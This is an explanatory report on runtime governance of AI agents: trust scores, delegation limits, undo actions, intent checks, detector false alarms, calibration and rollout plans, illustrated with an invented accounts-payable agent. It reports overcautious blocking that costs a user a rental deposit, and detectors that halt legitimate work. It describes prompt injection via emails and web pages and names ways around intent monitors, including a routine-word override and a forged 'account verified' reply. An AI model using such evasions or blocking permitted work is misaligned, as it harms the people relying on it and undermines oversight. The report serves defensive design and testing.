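Bhatia and Neuman note that a threshold set too high is harder to notice than one set too low, which lets through harmful actions that somebody notices. With too high a threshold, the system looks safe but sends so many requests that people learn to approve everything.

They would set the threshold mainly by how hard the action is to undo, instead of treating irreversibility as one rating among three, because it determines whether any remedy exists once something has gone wrong. These illustrative thresholds follow that idea:

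| Action | How to undo it | Runs alone at | Goes to a clerk at | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an invoice as matched | Change the mark back | 0.50 or more | 0.30 to 0.50 | Below 0.30 |
| Add a payment to the next run | Cancel it before the run | 0.70 or more | 0.50 to 0.70 | Below 0.50 |
| Pay immediately to an account on file | Ask the supplier for a refund | 0.90 or more | 0.60 to 0.90 | Below 0.60 |

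Reversibility alone isn't enough. A company can restore its supplier database from a backup, but if the agent wipes it on the day of the payment run, the delay may be expensive. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by reversibility and impact, which handles such cases better. Reversibility is most useful for comparing actions that could do similar damage, such as the two kinds of payment in the table.

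### When a safe refusal leaves someone worse off

Blocking an action can also do harm when the agent is halfway through a job. Bhatia and Neuman imagine a user who asks an assistant agent to secure a rental flat. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market. The user will lose this money if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond the permitted documents and stops everything.

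The monitor has protected the user's data, but the user has lost the deposit and the flat, with only an error message to explain why. A person dealing with the agency could have argued, asked for a manager, or decided that handing over the data was better than losing the money. Bhatia and Neuman object that the system made this choice without offering it to the user.

For reversible steps, Bhatia and Neuman borrow a database technique called Sagas, first published in 1987. It divides a job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, which runs if a later step fails. For example, the action might return reserved money to an account or cancel a pending charge. Existing agent systems keep compensating actions in the agent's plan. Bhatia and Neuman want to attach them to the permission, so that whoever can incur a cost can also reverse it, even if they never saw the plan.

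Suppose the accounts-payable agent applies a €1,500 credit note to an invoice, but the system lowers the agent to level 1 before it can pay the balance. The credit note has been used, and the supplier hasn't been paid. If the original permission included an instruction to release the credit note, the system could return the invoice and credit note to their earlier state.

The undo action would have to work even after the agent loses authority. At level 1 the agent may only read, and an epoch check would reject a permission issued before the level fell, so the company would have to exempt undo actions from both limits. The exemption should be narrow, because a general power to cancel would let a hijacked agent reverse genuine payments. Repeating the interrupted step is also risky. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that an agent may write a slightly different request the second time,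 so a payment system might treat the retry as a new payment.

Nothing attached to a permission can recover the deposit. When a loss is irreversible, Bhatia and Neuman say the system should let the user decide before it stops the job. A short summary would list what the agent has finished, what it has undone, what is pending and what nobody can reverse. The user could then choose between the deposit and the data. This works only if somebody is available to answer, and they leave open what should happen when the user is asleep. Where a company controls the order of the steps, it can avoid some of these cases by putting the irreversible step last. That isn't possible with the flat, because the deposit has to come first.

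### Whether easy undoing breeds carelessness

Bhatia and Neuman also worry that their remedy could encourage failures if it works well. When mistakes are easy to reverse, developers may lower the threshold to avoid bothering users, and agents may guess and fail more often. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else bears some of the consequences. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in agent systems.

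Lighter checks on reversible actions can also be good design. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because version control lets the developer review the changes afterwards. The same developer gains the speed and cleans up any mistakes. The worry applies more strongly when the cleanup falls to someone else, for instance if the security team lowered the threshold to reduce its own workload and left the accounts department to sort out reversed payments with suppliers.

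To discourage carelessness, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every undo action permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused the failure, even if no harm remains. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses. Recording near misses is useful, but an automatic penalty could count against an agent that had done nothing wrong, such as one whose work was interrupted by a false alarm. The penalty also applies to the agent even though the developer chose the threshold. The company could instead record the cause of each undo action and lower the score only when the agent was at fault.

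## Passing trust on when agents delegate

A trust score describes one agent, but agents often hand part of their work to others. Suppose an email in a supplier's name asks a company to change the supplier's bank details. A fixed rule sends the change to a clerk, but first the accounts-payable agent gathers information for the clerk. It asks the company's supplier-checking agent to look into the request, and that agent asks a third, run by an outside firm that keeps records on businesses and their bank accounts. The reply comes back through the same agents, and a clerk who reads "account verified" may decide not to phone the supplier.

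What each agent can pass on depends on whether the next one belongs to the same company (the details are illustrative):

| | From the accounts-payable agent to the checker | From the checker to the outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read one supplier's record for ten minutes | None in the company's systems |
| Purpose | Find out whether the supplier has changed banks | Find out who holds this account |
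| Trust score | One system calculates both agents' scores | The firm doesn't know how the company calculates its scores |
| Evidence | The email, the order and the log of calls | Only what the company is willing to show an outsider |

### Permissions that can only shrink

Designs for delegation commonly let an agent pass on some or all of its own permissions, but no others. In an example from Microsoft, a parent agent that can read and write gives a child agent read-only permission. Microsoft (2026) applies the same principle to declared purposes. The coordinating agent declares the overall purpose, and each agent below it inherits a narrower version.

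*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) uses a central service to control delegation. The service contains no language model that could follow planted instructions. To delegate, an agent requests a token from the service, which is a signed record of what the next agent may do. The service issues the token only if the requested permissions are a subset of the agent's own, and agents can't sign tokens themselves. Each token contains a code computed from the previous token, so an investigator can trace any action back to the person who started the work.

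Reducing permissions with each delegation limits what an agent can do directly, but not the effect its answers can have. The outside agent has no access to the company's systems, but if it wrongly reports that the thief's account belongs to the supplier and the clerk believes it, the company pays the thief.

### The toolkit's trust ceiling

*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, describes a similar limit on trust scores. An agent cannot have a higher trust level than the agent it is working for. If the accounts-payable agent scored 650 and the checker 850, the checker's score would be capped at 650 while it worked on the request.

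Without this ceiling, an agent that had lost the company's trust could ask a better-trusted one to act for it. In Microsoft's example settings, an agent needs at least 700 points to coordinate other agents, so the capped checker could not pass the work on. However, a false alarm about the parent also restricts a reliable specialist. The guide doesn't explain whether the cap moves if the parent's score falls after the hand-over. If it doesn't, the checker could keep working at a higher trust level than its parent now has.

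The ceiling also works in only one direction. If the accounts-payable agent scored 850 and the checker 450, the ceiling would not change either score, and the more trusted agent could act on the less trusted one's answer. The company could address this by rating the answer no higher than the least trusted agent that handled it. That would be harder for an answer from outside the company, which has no score of its own for the third agent until it has used that agent for a while.

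### News of a compromised agent

An agent can also go wrong after it has delegated, while the agents below it still hold valid credentials. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a way to pass this information on. (Their design is unrelated to Agentic-ZTA, which uses agents to score requests.) They separate the permissions an agent has received from those it can currently use, which can shrink and recover but never exceed the permissions received.

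An outside monitor reports that an agent's condition is normal, degraded or compromised. Before each call, the decision point checks five things:

1. The agent received permission for this action through the chain behind the request.
2. The current mode of this branch of the work allows the action. The mode is normal, restricted or "jail", which leaves only a few harmless actions.
3. The company's ordinary rules allow it.
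4. The agent's own reported condition allows it.
5. The condition of every relevant agent above it in the chain allows it.

The call goes ahead only if it passes all five. Company policy determines which agents are relevant to each action, so a problem with the agent at the top of the chain might stop the checker from changing a record but not from reading one.

Warnings can also pass up the chain, from an agent to the one that delegated to it. If the checker reads a web page containing a planted instruction, the system can restrict the accounts-payable agent's work on that supplier's request while the day's other invoices continue. But if the accounts-payable agent keeps notes from one invoice to the next, the instruction could spread through those notes to work that the system still treats as unaffected.

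Khan and Syed haven't tested the design in an experiment. They give logical arguments for five properties, such as that an agent never exceeds its original permissions, and work through six cases. In these, a person delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which has permission to read and write:

| Situation | What agent C may do |
|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | Read and write |
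| A is degraded, and policy makes A relevant only to writing | Read only |
| The record of A's condition is missing or out of date | Not write |
| C has taken in untrusted material | Not write in this branch; other branches continue |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | The same as before |
| C never received permission to write | Not write, whatever the agents' condition |

These outcomes follow from the rules by definition, so they give no evidence that the design would contain a real attack. For a future test, Khan and Syed suggest comparing the design with a system that has the same permissions and tools but checks only the agent making the call. The test would vary where and when trouble starts, then record which actions each system still allows, whether unaffected branches keep working, and how long decisions take. Khan and Syed acknowledge that a well-configured system that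 already considers the whole chain might work equally well.

The design also depends on the monitor. If nobody notices that an email has misled the accounts-payable agent, there is nothing to pass on. If the monitor stops reporting, the third case applies, and the system blocks every action that needs the missing record. Blocking is a safe default for payments, but a broken monitor could hold up the whole payment run. The design does not cancel actions already under way.

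### Checking purpose along the chain

At each hand-over, Patil's system also checks whether the work still matches the intent of the user's original request. Of the seven properties the system enforces, this is the only one Patil treats as a matter of probability. The other six, including whether permissions have shrunk and whether a call is on the permitted list, have definite answers.

He illustrates the difficulty with eight descriptions of tasks that could be innocent or harmful. In one, an agent must cross-reference applicants' data with external databases, which might mean detecting fraud or carrying out unauthorised surveillance. The wording is the same either way, so checking the wording alone can't distinguish the two. He also appeals to Rice's theorem, but only as an analogy, because a task description is not a program.

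The intent check has three layers. A filter first looks for words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then compares the original goal with the new task and decides whether they contradict each other. If the model finds a contradiction, a third layer overrules it when the task contains a routine word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no forbidden word. This override reduces false alarms but makes the check easy to evade. For example, it could let through a planted request to "verify" a supplier by sending its records to a stranger.

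Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios from government work, of which 150 were attacks. None of the combinations below produced a false alarm on the other 366.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% |
| Intent, with a model trained on government examples | 88.3% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% |
| Permitted types of output | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 100% |
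| All three | 100% |

The 88.3% figure can't be a share of 150 attacks, because 132 of 150 is 88.0% and 133 is 88.7%. It matches the result of a separate test on the 190 government examples, so it probably comes from there. When attackers reworded their requests more cleverly, 20 of 23 got past the intent check.

The two definite checks caught every attack without the intent check. Patil says the intent check helps by stopping some attacks earlier, before the next agent receives a token. But he designed both the defence and the benchmark, and he built the attacks so that at least one check could catch them. He acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and had an innocent description. A false "account verified" would be one such attack. The test therefore leaves out the cases where a good estimate of intent would matter most.

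The evidence for the six definite properties is better. A program that explores every state of a simplified model checked more than 2.7 million states and found no violations. This check covers only the design, so the software could still contain mistakes. The whole system also depends on the central service, and an attacker who took it over could issue any token. Patil suggests running three copies of the service and requiring two to sign. In a simulation, this setup kept working when one copy crashed or produced bad signatures.

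### Three options for a score from outside

A central service suits a single company, or several organisations that agree to trust it. The supplier checker and the outside agent have no such service in common. Suppose the outside agent replies that the account belongs to the supplier, with a score of 0.92. Bhatia and Neuman discuss a slightly different number, an estimate that an action matches what the user wanted, but they identify three options that apply here too:

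- **Believe the score.** The company then relies on a judgement made by another firm's standards.
- **Rebuild it.** The company would have to repeat the work without the firm's records, which may be impossible.
- **Ask for the evidence.** The firm might have to reveal private logs, including what other customers have told it.

Permissions are easier to pass between companies than trust scores because a limit such as "up to €10,000" means the same thing to both. A score depends on the evidence behind it and how each item was weighted. Bhatia and Neuman point out that a company can safely reuse its own earlier check, since it is asking the same question again. A different company may not be able to rely on that check, because it may not accept the same risks.

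They therefore claim that passing on a bare score is worse than passing on nothing if the receiver trusts it naively. Without a score, it is clear that the receiver must make its own assessment, whereas a score looks as if somebody has already checked it. They propose that the sender either include a cryptographic summary of its evidence or omit the score. They don't know whether such a summary could be informative without revealing private data, and they conjecture that trust can't be transferred without the evidence behind it.

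### Whether a bare score is worse than none

This claim depends largely on its condition about naive trust. A receiver that is free to ignore a number loses nothing by having it, so any harm depends on how people and programs use it. Bhatia and Neuman say that engineers tend to treat such estimates as facts, which is plausible, but they cite no study of this.

A shared standard could give the score a meaning if it defined what the values mean as well as their range. For example, 0.92 could mean that 92% of accounts with that score turn out to belong to the named supplier. This could work for bank accounts because the real owner usually becomes known. It would work less well for intent because often nobody can confirm it afterwards.

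The company could also learn what the firm's scores are worth from its own records, without seeing the evidence. Suppose the firm gives a high score to 95% of genuine changes of bank and 60% of fraudulent ones. If one request in 50 is fraudulent, a high score lowers the chance of fraud from 2% to about 1.3%. That is useful, but hardly a reason to skip the phone call. The company would also need years to find this out, because at about 75 such requests a year it would see only one or two frauds. (These figures are illustrative.)

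Liability is another possible answer. If the firm promised to repay any loss on an account it had approved, the company could rely on the promise even if it didn't understand the score. The firm would also have a reason to score carefully, and might have to show its logs only in a dispute. But the company would need to settle in advance who pays when several agents contributed to the mistake. Bhatia and Neuman describe a similar question as unsettled, namely which company must carry out the remedy after a failure.

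An independent auditor seems more promising, because it could check the firm's logs without disclosing them to customers and publish how often the scores prove right. But that figure would be an average, which might not hold for an unusual supplier, and the auditor would have to repeat the work when the firm changed its model.

The sender could also pass on facts instead of a judgement. In the design by He and Yu, independent evaluators receive a structured record of the proposed action, the relevant circumstances, the policies applied, the risk and the limits of any permission, so they can reassess the action without the agent's private reasoning. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the checking system, and the record could contain confidential details. For a supplier check, though, the record might be just a short statement, signed by the firm, that the bank had confirmed the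 account holder's name on a certain date. The signature would prove only who made the statement, but the clerk would know what the firm had checked.

These replies show that an outside score can be useful, but they all add something to the number, such as a track record, a guarantee or an audit. Until the company has one of these, it could use outside scores only to be more careful, never less. It would hold the payment if the score was low, but the clerk would still phone the supplier if it was high. However, a faulty or hostile agent could delay payments to honest suppliers by giving them low scores.

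### A draft on requests that pass through several agents

Some of these problems need shared technical rules. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out seven threats and nine security requirements. The threats include an agent that alters instructions before forwarding them, a forged request that appears to come from the user, and a gradual change of meaning as each agent rephrases the task.

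Jiang and colleagues compare places to check a request. A check only at the final system may miss changes made along the way. If every agent checks the request, a malicious one can lie, and each agent sees what the user wants. They recommend checking the origin at the start, where a system can still tell which program made the request and whether the user agreed. The request then carries protected evidence of both. Other systems verify that evidence when the request crosses a boundary, and the final system checks it again before acting.

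An agent that only forwards a request should leave it unchanged, and one that rewrites it may narrow the permissions but never widen them. The next agent may not be able to tell from a short instruction what the user wanted, so the original limits have to be passed on with it. For the supplier check, these limits might allow the outside agent to confirm the account holder but not to contact the supplier. Jiang and colleagues also want records to show when somebody broke a limit and when an expected check, such as a phone call to the supplier, never happened.

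The draft leaves the protocol, message format, token contents and processing rules to other documents. It requires the final system to compare each call with the original limits, but doesn't define how to tell whether a loosely worded request covers the call. Its two detailed scenarios focus on forged requests and altered instructions rather than gradual changes of meaning. A system may use its own locally maintained risk signals when deciding whether to accept a request, so it doesn't have to rely on another company's score.

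Version 03 of the draft, written by four Huawei employees, is dated 22 June 2026 and expires on 24 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it. It is meant to inform other work and would not become a standard. The IETF's entry for the previous version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, and such drafts can be cited only as work in progress. A company can use it as a checklist, but a supplier that claims to comply with it might still use messages that no other company's agents understand.

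## Testing the scores and bringing them into use

Before a company lets a trust score stop any work, it needs to know how often the score is wrong. Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a large firm's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These figures are illustrative.)

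true alarms = 95% × 100 = 95

false alarms = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of software that finds unauthorised agents on office computers. At three minutes each, the false alarms would keep more than 60 analysts busy all day. Alarms that interrupt other employees do more harm, because people soon stop trusting the detector.

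The firm could look for a detector with a lower false alarm rate, or score only the actions that could do serious damage. In the table, 20,000 of the million actions are high-risk, and they include 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

| Actions scored | False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
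| All | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| High-risk only | 1% | 86 | 199 | 30% |
| High-risk only | 0.1% | 86 | 20 | 81% |

Scoring only high-risk actions helps a great deal, but ten harmful actions a day never get a score.

The table also overstates how well a detector would do at the lower false alarm rates, because it assumes that the detector still catches 95% of the harm. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harm, as Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent shows. A fast first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged calls cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. At the large firm, the first check alone would catch about 93 harmful actions and raise 85,000 false alarms, while both together would catch 83 and raise 4,000. Even with both checks, only about 2% of alarms would be real. That may be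 acceptable for a coding agent that retries after a false alarm, but not if an analyst has to review each one.

A detector's alarms can look more reliable in testing than they would be in use if the test contains an unusually large share of harmful runs. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of its best detector's alarms were real, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. But 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, a share the paper calls realistic. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, about one alarm in 590 would be real.

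### How much testing a low error rate needs

Finding no false alarms in a small test is weak evidence that a system will raise few in use. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports none on 110 harmless readings of business data, but gives an upper limit of 2.7% for the true rate. At that limit, the large firm would get 27,000 false alarms a day.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n. A team therefore needs about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

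The harmless examples also have to resemble the company's own work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on ordinary replies from agents' tools. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool replies in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. The flagged replies contained no instructions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.5% rate for a product that a customer could find unusable.

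*Parallax* (2026) found the cause of a similar failure. When its classifier scored every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate ones. Because the classifier had learned from the text of injections, it mistook ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, for attacks in 14 of these cases. When the system sent the troublesome types to a more careful evaluator, it blocked no legitimate actions.

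*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) found no false alarms among 270 harmless add-ons for agents. But the researchers generated the add-ons themselves, and they acknowledge that those from real installations, which often run code and use the network, would be a harder test.

### Calibration when nobody knows the right answer

A score is calibrated if its values match the share of actions that turn out to be what the company wanted. Of 200 payments that score about 0.9, about 180 should be payments the company wanted. To check this, the team groups past actions by score and counts how many in each group the company wanted.

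Testing the scores requires someone to know which actions were good, a problem Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox. Developers tune their thresholds using feedback and approval rates, but these measure what users will tolerate, and users may tolerate an action that the system misjudged.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that gave every action a score of 0.97 would be perfectly calibrated against those approvals but would not separate safe actions from risky ones. Approvals also change as people tire, as they did in Anthropic's study of testers, so a score tuned on the testers' answers would rate the same commands as safer late in the session.

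The company never learns whether a payment it blocked would have been fine. If it recalibrates the scores using only the payments it allowed, it can't find its false alarms.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes policies that return the probability that an agent's next action will break a rule. It lists risk calibration as an open problem, even though a broken rule is easier to confirm than a misread intention.

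The company can avoid part of the paradox by defining the score more narrowly, as the probability that nobody will dispute or reverse a payment within 90 days. This score wouldn't measure intent and would miss any harm that nobody notices, but the team could calibrate it against the company's own records.

### Policies graded by their own scores

An evaluation is circular when it grades a policy by the same score the policy uses to make decisions. Shihab and colleagues evaluated TRAP this way, using the readiness score that also sets an agent's authority. They acknowledge that the result is not an independent measure of safety. If a forged invoice fooled the agent without lowering its readiness score, the agent could pay the thief and TRAP would still get a perfect mark.

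The choice of measure can change the results a lot. After a sudden fall, a trust-only version of the policy held too much authority for 17.24 of the 20 bad intervals when judged by the combined readiness score, but for 1.65 when judged by trust alone. TRAP's figure was 0.81, so it still did best, but by a much smaller margin. TRAP's failure in the slow decline is more convincing evidence, because it failed there by its own measure.

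Using a model to grade another model can create the same problem. *MI9* (2025) tests an agent-governance system on logs written by Gemini 2.5 models, and a Gemini 2.5 model judges the results. The system's detection follows fixed rules, and the judge doesn't see the correct answers, which makes the test less circular. But any kind of failure that Gemini left out of the logs would be missing from the test. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) warns that calibration and panels of several judges only partly solve this.

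Data from real use can be circular too. Anthropic had a model re-grade coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where the classifier makes the decisions. If the pipeline and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, the auto mode sessions will look less harmful than they are. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

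### Evidence from outside the score

Planted test cases help because whoever wrote them knows the right answer. They lose their value if the team tunes the score on them, so some have to be held back. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. *AgentRedBench* goes further and excludes whole services, such as Slack and Salesforce, from the attacks used to train its detector. The invented company could tune its score on attacks in emailed invoices, then test it on attacks hidden in the comments on purchase orders.

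Independent labelling means that two people judge the same actions without seeing the score or each other's answers. Their raw agreement can be misleading when nearly everything is acceptable. If each labels 95% of actions acceptable, they will agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Suppose they actually agree on 94%:

agreement beyond chance = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

That is poor, since perfect agreement would give 1. A score tuned on such labels would partly reflect who did the labelling.

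Labellers often disagree because the rule is unclear. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 20 false alarms from a system that checks agents against written promises, and attributed seven to ambiguous policy. In one case, a user named a file and asked the agent to share it with someone outside the company. The policy told agents to read a file before sharing it externally, but the user had already chosen this one, so it was unclear whether the agent needed to open it. The labels were also imperfect, as one run counted as a false alarm also contained a genuine error, a payment to an account called "UNKNOWN_IBAN". Labellers should therefore be able to answer "unclear", and the company should rewrite any rule that often gets that answer.

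A random sample of 1,000 actions from the large firm would probably contain no harmful ones, so the team should label more of the low-scoring and high-risk actions. It should also label some high-scoring actions, or it will never find harmful actions that the score misses.

Later events provide a third kind of evidence. Suppliers complain about missing payments, banks recall transfers, and the warehouse reports that goods never arrived. To find false alarms, a clerk could fully investigate a random sample of the payments stopped because of their scores and release the legitimate ones.

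### A test plan with pass marks

These tests would suit the accounts-payable agent. The methods and pass marks are illustrative.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Replay a month of invoices that finance has already checked, about 4,800 calls | At most 12 wrong holds |
| Injected instructions | Run 60 hidden attacks, written by people who didn't tune the score and reworded after each refusal | No attack leads to a payment |
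| Slow decline | Corrupt a growing share of the agent's order lookups over 5, 10, 20 and 40 invoices | The agent loses the power to pay before its second wrong payment |
| Model update | Change the agent's model in a test copy | Old approvals lapse, and the agent can't pay alone until it passes the other tests again |
| New agent without history | Start a copy with an empty record | It can read on the first day, but can't pay alone until clerks have checked 300 of its payments and found no errors |

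The first pass mark assumes that finance will accept one wrong hold a day, or 20 in a working month. If the true rate were that high, a month would have 12 or fewer wrong holds only about 4% of the time. The team should count the agent's own mistakes separately, as *AgentGuardian* (2026) does. For example, a payment that fails because the agent misread a scanned invoice isn't a wrong refusal caused by the score.

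If sixty attacks all failed, that would support a success rate below about 5%. The team should run them on an isolated copy with the fixed rules switched off, because otherwise they might credit the score with stopping an attack that a rule stopped. The score may well fail this test, since it is based on little evidence that could distinguish a forged invoice from a real one. A failure would show which fixed rules the company should not relax.

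A scoring system that blocked everything would pass the injection test, so the company needs to consider the results of both tests together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also calls for both results for the systems it describes. It argues that good controls can make agents more useful by preventing failures that would take them out of service, but it reports no measurements of a deployed system.

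In the slow-decline test, the team changes the agent's work and checks whether the score responds. Lowering the score directly would test only whether the permissions follow the score, not whether the score falls when the agent's work declines.

For the model update, the plan follows *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, which does not assume that an agent keeps its authority after a relevant change just because its identity is the same. A run of 300 payments without an error would support an error rate below 1%. At 60 invoices a day, the new agent would need about a week to complete that run before it could act independently.

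### From recording to blocking

The company can introduce the score in four stages, with its fixed rules in force throughout. The details are again illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Delay and cost added | Logs kept | Who answers for a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | A month of scores, and a pass in the ordinary-work test | No delay; computing costs for each scored call | The call, its signals, the score and all software versions | Nobody, since the score blocks nothing |
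| Alert | One alert in five leads to a correction, and the score passes the injection test | No delay; a few minutes of an analyst's time per alert | Also each alert, who read it and what they decided | Nobody; the head of security answers for needless alerts |
| Restrict low-cost actions | Three months with under one wrong hold a day, and passes in the other three tests | About a second per scored call; clerks' time for releases | Also the reason for each hold and the time until release | The finance manager, who sets the threshold |
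| Block | To stay at this stage, a pass in every test each quarter and after each update | The same, plus the cost of late payments | Also who approved the current settings, and on what evidence | The finance manager, with a clerk on duty to reverse mistakes |

In the third stage, a company might use the score to hold an email or delay marking an invoice as matched, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. It could not use the score to refuse a payment until the fourth stage.

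In record-only mode, unlike in later stages, low-scoring actions still run, so the company finds out what happens to them. But a month of 1,200 payments would contain fewer than one fraud on average, so the company has to rely on planted cases for nearly all its evidence about misses.

Checking in two steps can limit the delay. If the company's classifier flagged calls at the same rate as Anthropic's first check, only about 20 of the 240 daily calls would need the slower second check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says cost and delay may increase slightly but gives no figures.

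In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a minimum bundle of evidence for every action that changes something. They also suggest four tests for deciding where to enforce a rule: whether the system can observe the relevant facts, reach a decision from them, do so in time, and prove afterwards that it did. A rule against paying for undelivered goods would fail the first test until somebody connected the warehouse's records to the system.

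The alerts need protection too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that somebody could use a cheap detector to find an agent's failures and quietly remove them before anyone investigates. It recommends including the alerts in the audit trail, so that deleting or filtering them leaves a trace. Logs of real work also contain personal data that people may have a right to see or delete, so the company should decide in advance what to keep and for how long.

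The company should record who approved each move to a higher stage and why. Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture* recommends such a record for each level of an agent's permissions, listing the approver, the scores, and the versions of the test data and marking scheme.

One person should be accountable for both kinds of error. If the security team set the threshold and were accountable only for fraud, it would have an incentive to set it high and leave finance to deal with unpaid suppliers.

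Anthropic also introduced its classifier gradually. Auto mode started as a research preview. It later became the default on several plans but remained optional for enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

### What companies have in place

Few companies say they can stop an agent in time. For its *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), Cybersecurity Insiders asked 1,253 security and IT professionals early in the year whether their organisation could prevent a risky action by an AI system before it happened.

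| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, for agent actions | 9% |
| For some actions but not all | 24% |
| No, they would find it only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| No, they can't see what agents do | 32% |

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling AI use, supported the survey. The report's summary also overstates how many organisations discover what an agent did only after the event. It gives 91%, but this includes the 24% that can block some actions, so the figure should be 67%.

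Some respondents may have had nothing to block, since 34% in the same survey had agents only in experiments and 10% prohibited them. Another 24% used them in limited production, 9% used them at scale, and 23% reported unofficial use. Still, 37% said an AI tool had caused an operational problem in the past year, and 8% described the disruption as significant.

The published results don't show how many companies use a trust score or try to judge intent. The closest survey question was about zero trust, defined as including access based on changing risk. Of the respondents, 21% said their AI security was built on zero trust and 41% applied it in part. But 65% said their zero trust controls could not secure non-human identities, the accounts that agents and other software use.

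Another vendor's survey is harder to interpret. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents, while BriefGlance's *Darktrace Finds 76% of Security Pros Worry About AI Agent Risks* gives 76% for what seems to be the same concern. Darktrace surveyed roughly 1,500 people, and the two figures may come from different questions. BriefGlance also reports that only 37% of organisations have a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down eight percentage points in a year.

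All these figures may already be out of date. Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) reports that MCP traffic quadrupled in the ten weeks before late July. Companies may have added controls since the surveys, but they are probably using more agents too.

### Tests by outsiders

Vendors often publish no error rates. HashiCorp's *From zero trust to continuous trust*, for example, argues for checking every action as it happens and recommends three products, but gives no test results.

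Anthropic has published more than most, including two outside tests that it arranged. CDT (2025), a US non-profit, ranks assessments by how independent the assessor is, and notes that insiders' access allows a more thorough check. Apollo Research's work had some of that benefit, because Anthropic used Apollo's attacks to improve the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode with 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test could show very little about what the classifier added.

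BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a study with less favorable results, which used 128 scenarios. The tasks included cleaning up old code branches and cancelling jobs, and the researchers varied how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

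Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Auto mode exempts some actions from the classifier, and only 160 of the study's 253 actions reached it. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were exempt actions. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions it judged and should have blocked. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work should give better results. A Claude model did the labelling, with human checks, so this test is also partly circular.

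Claude Code's classifier judges individual actions and doesn't keep a running trust score. No one appears to have published an independent test of a deployed enterprise trust score, either for Microsoft's toolkit or for the commercial products whose vendors say they detect changes in an agent's intent.
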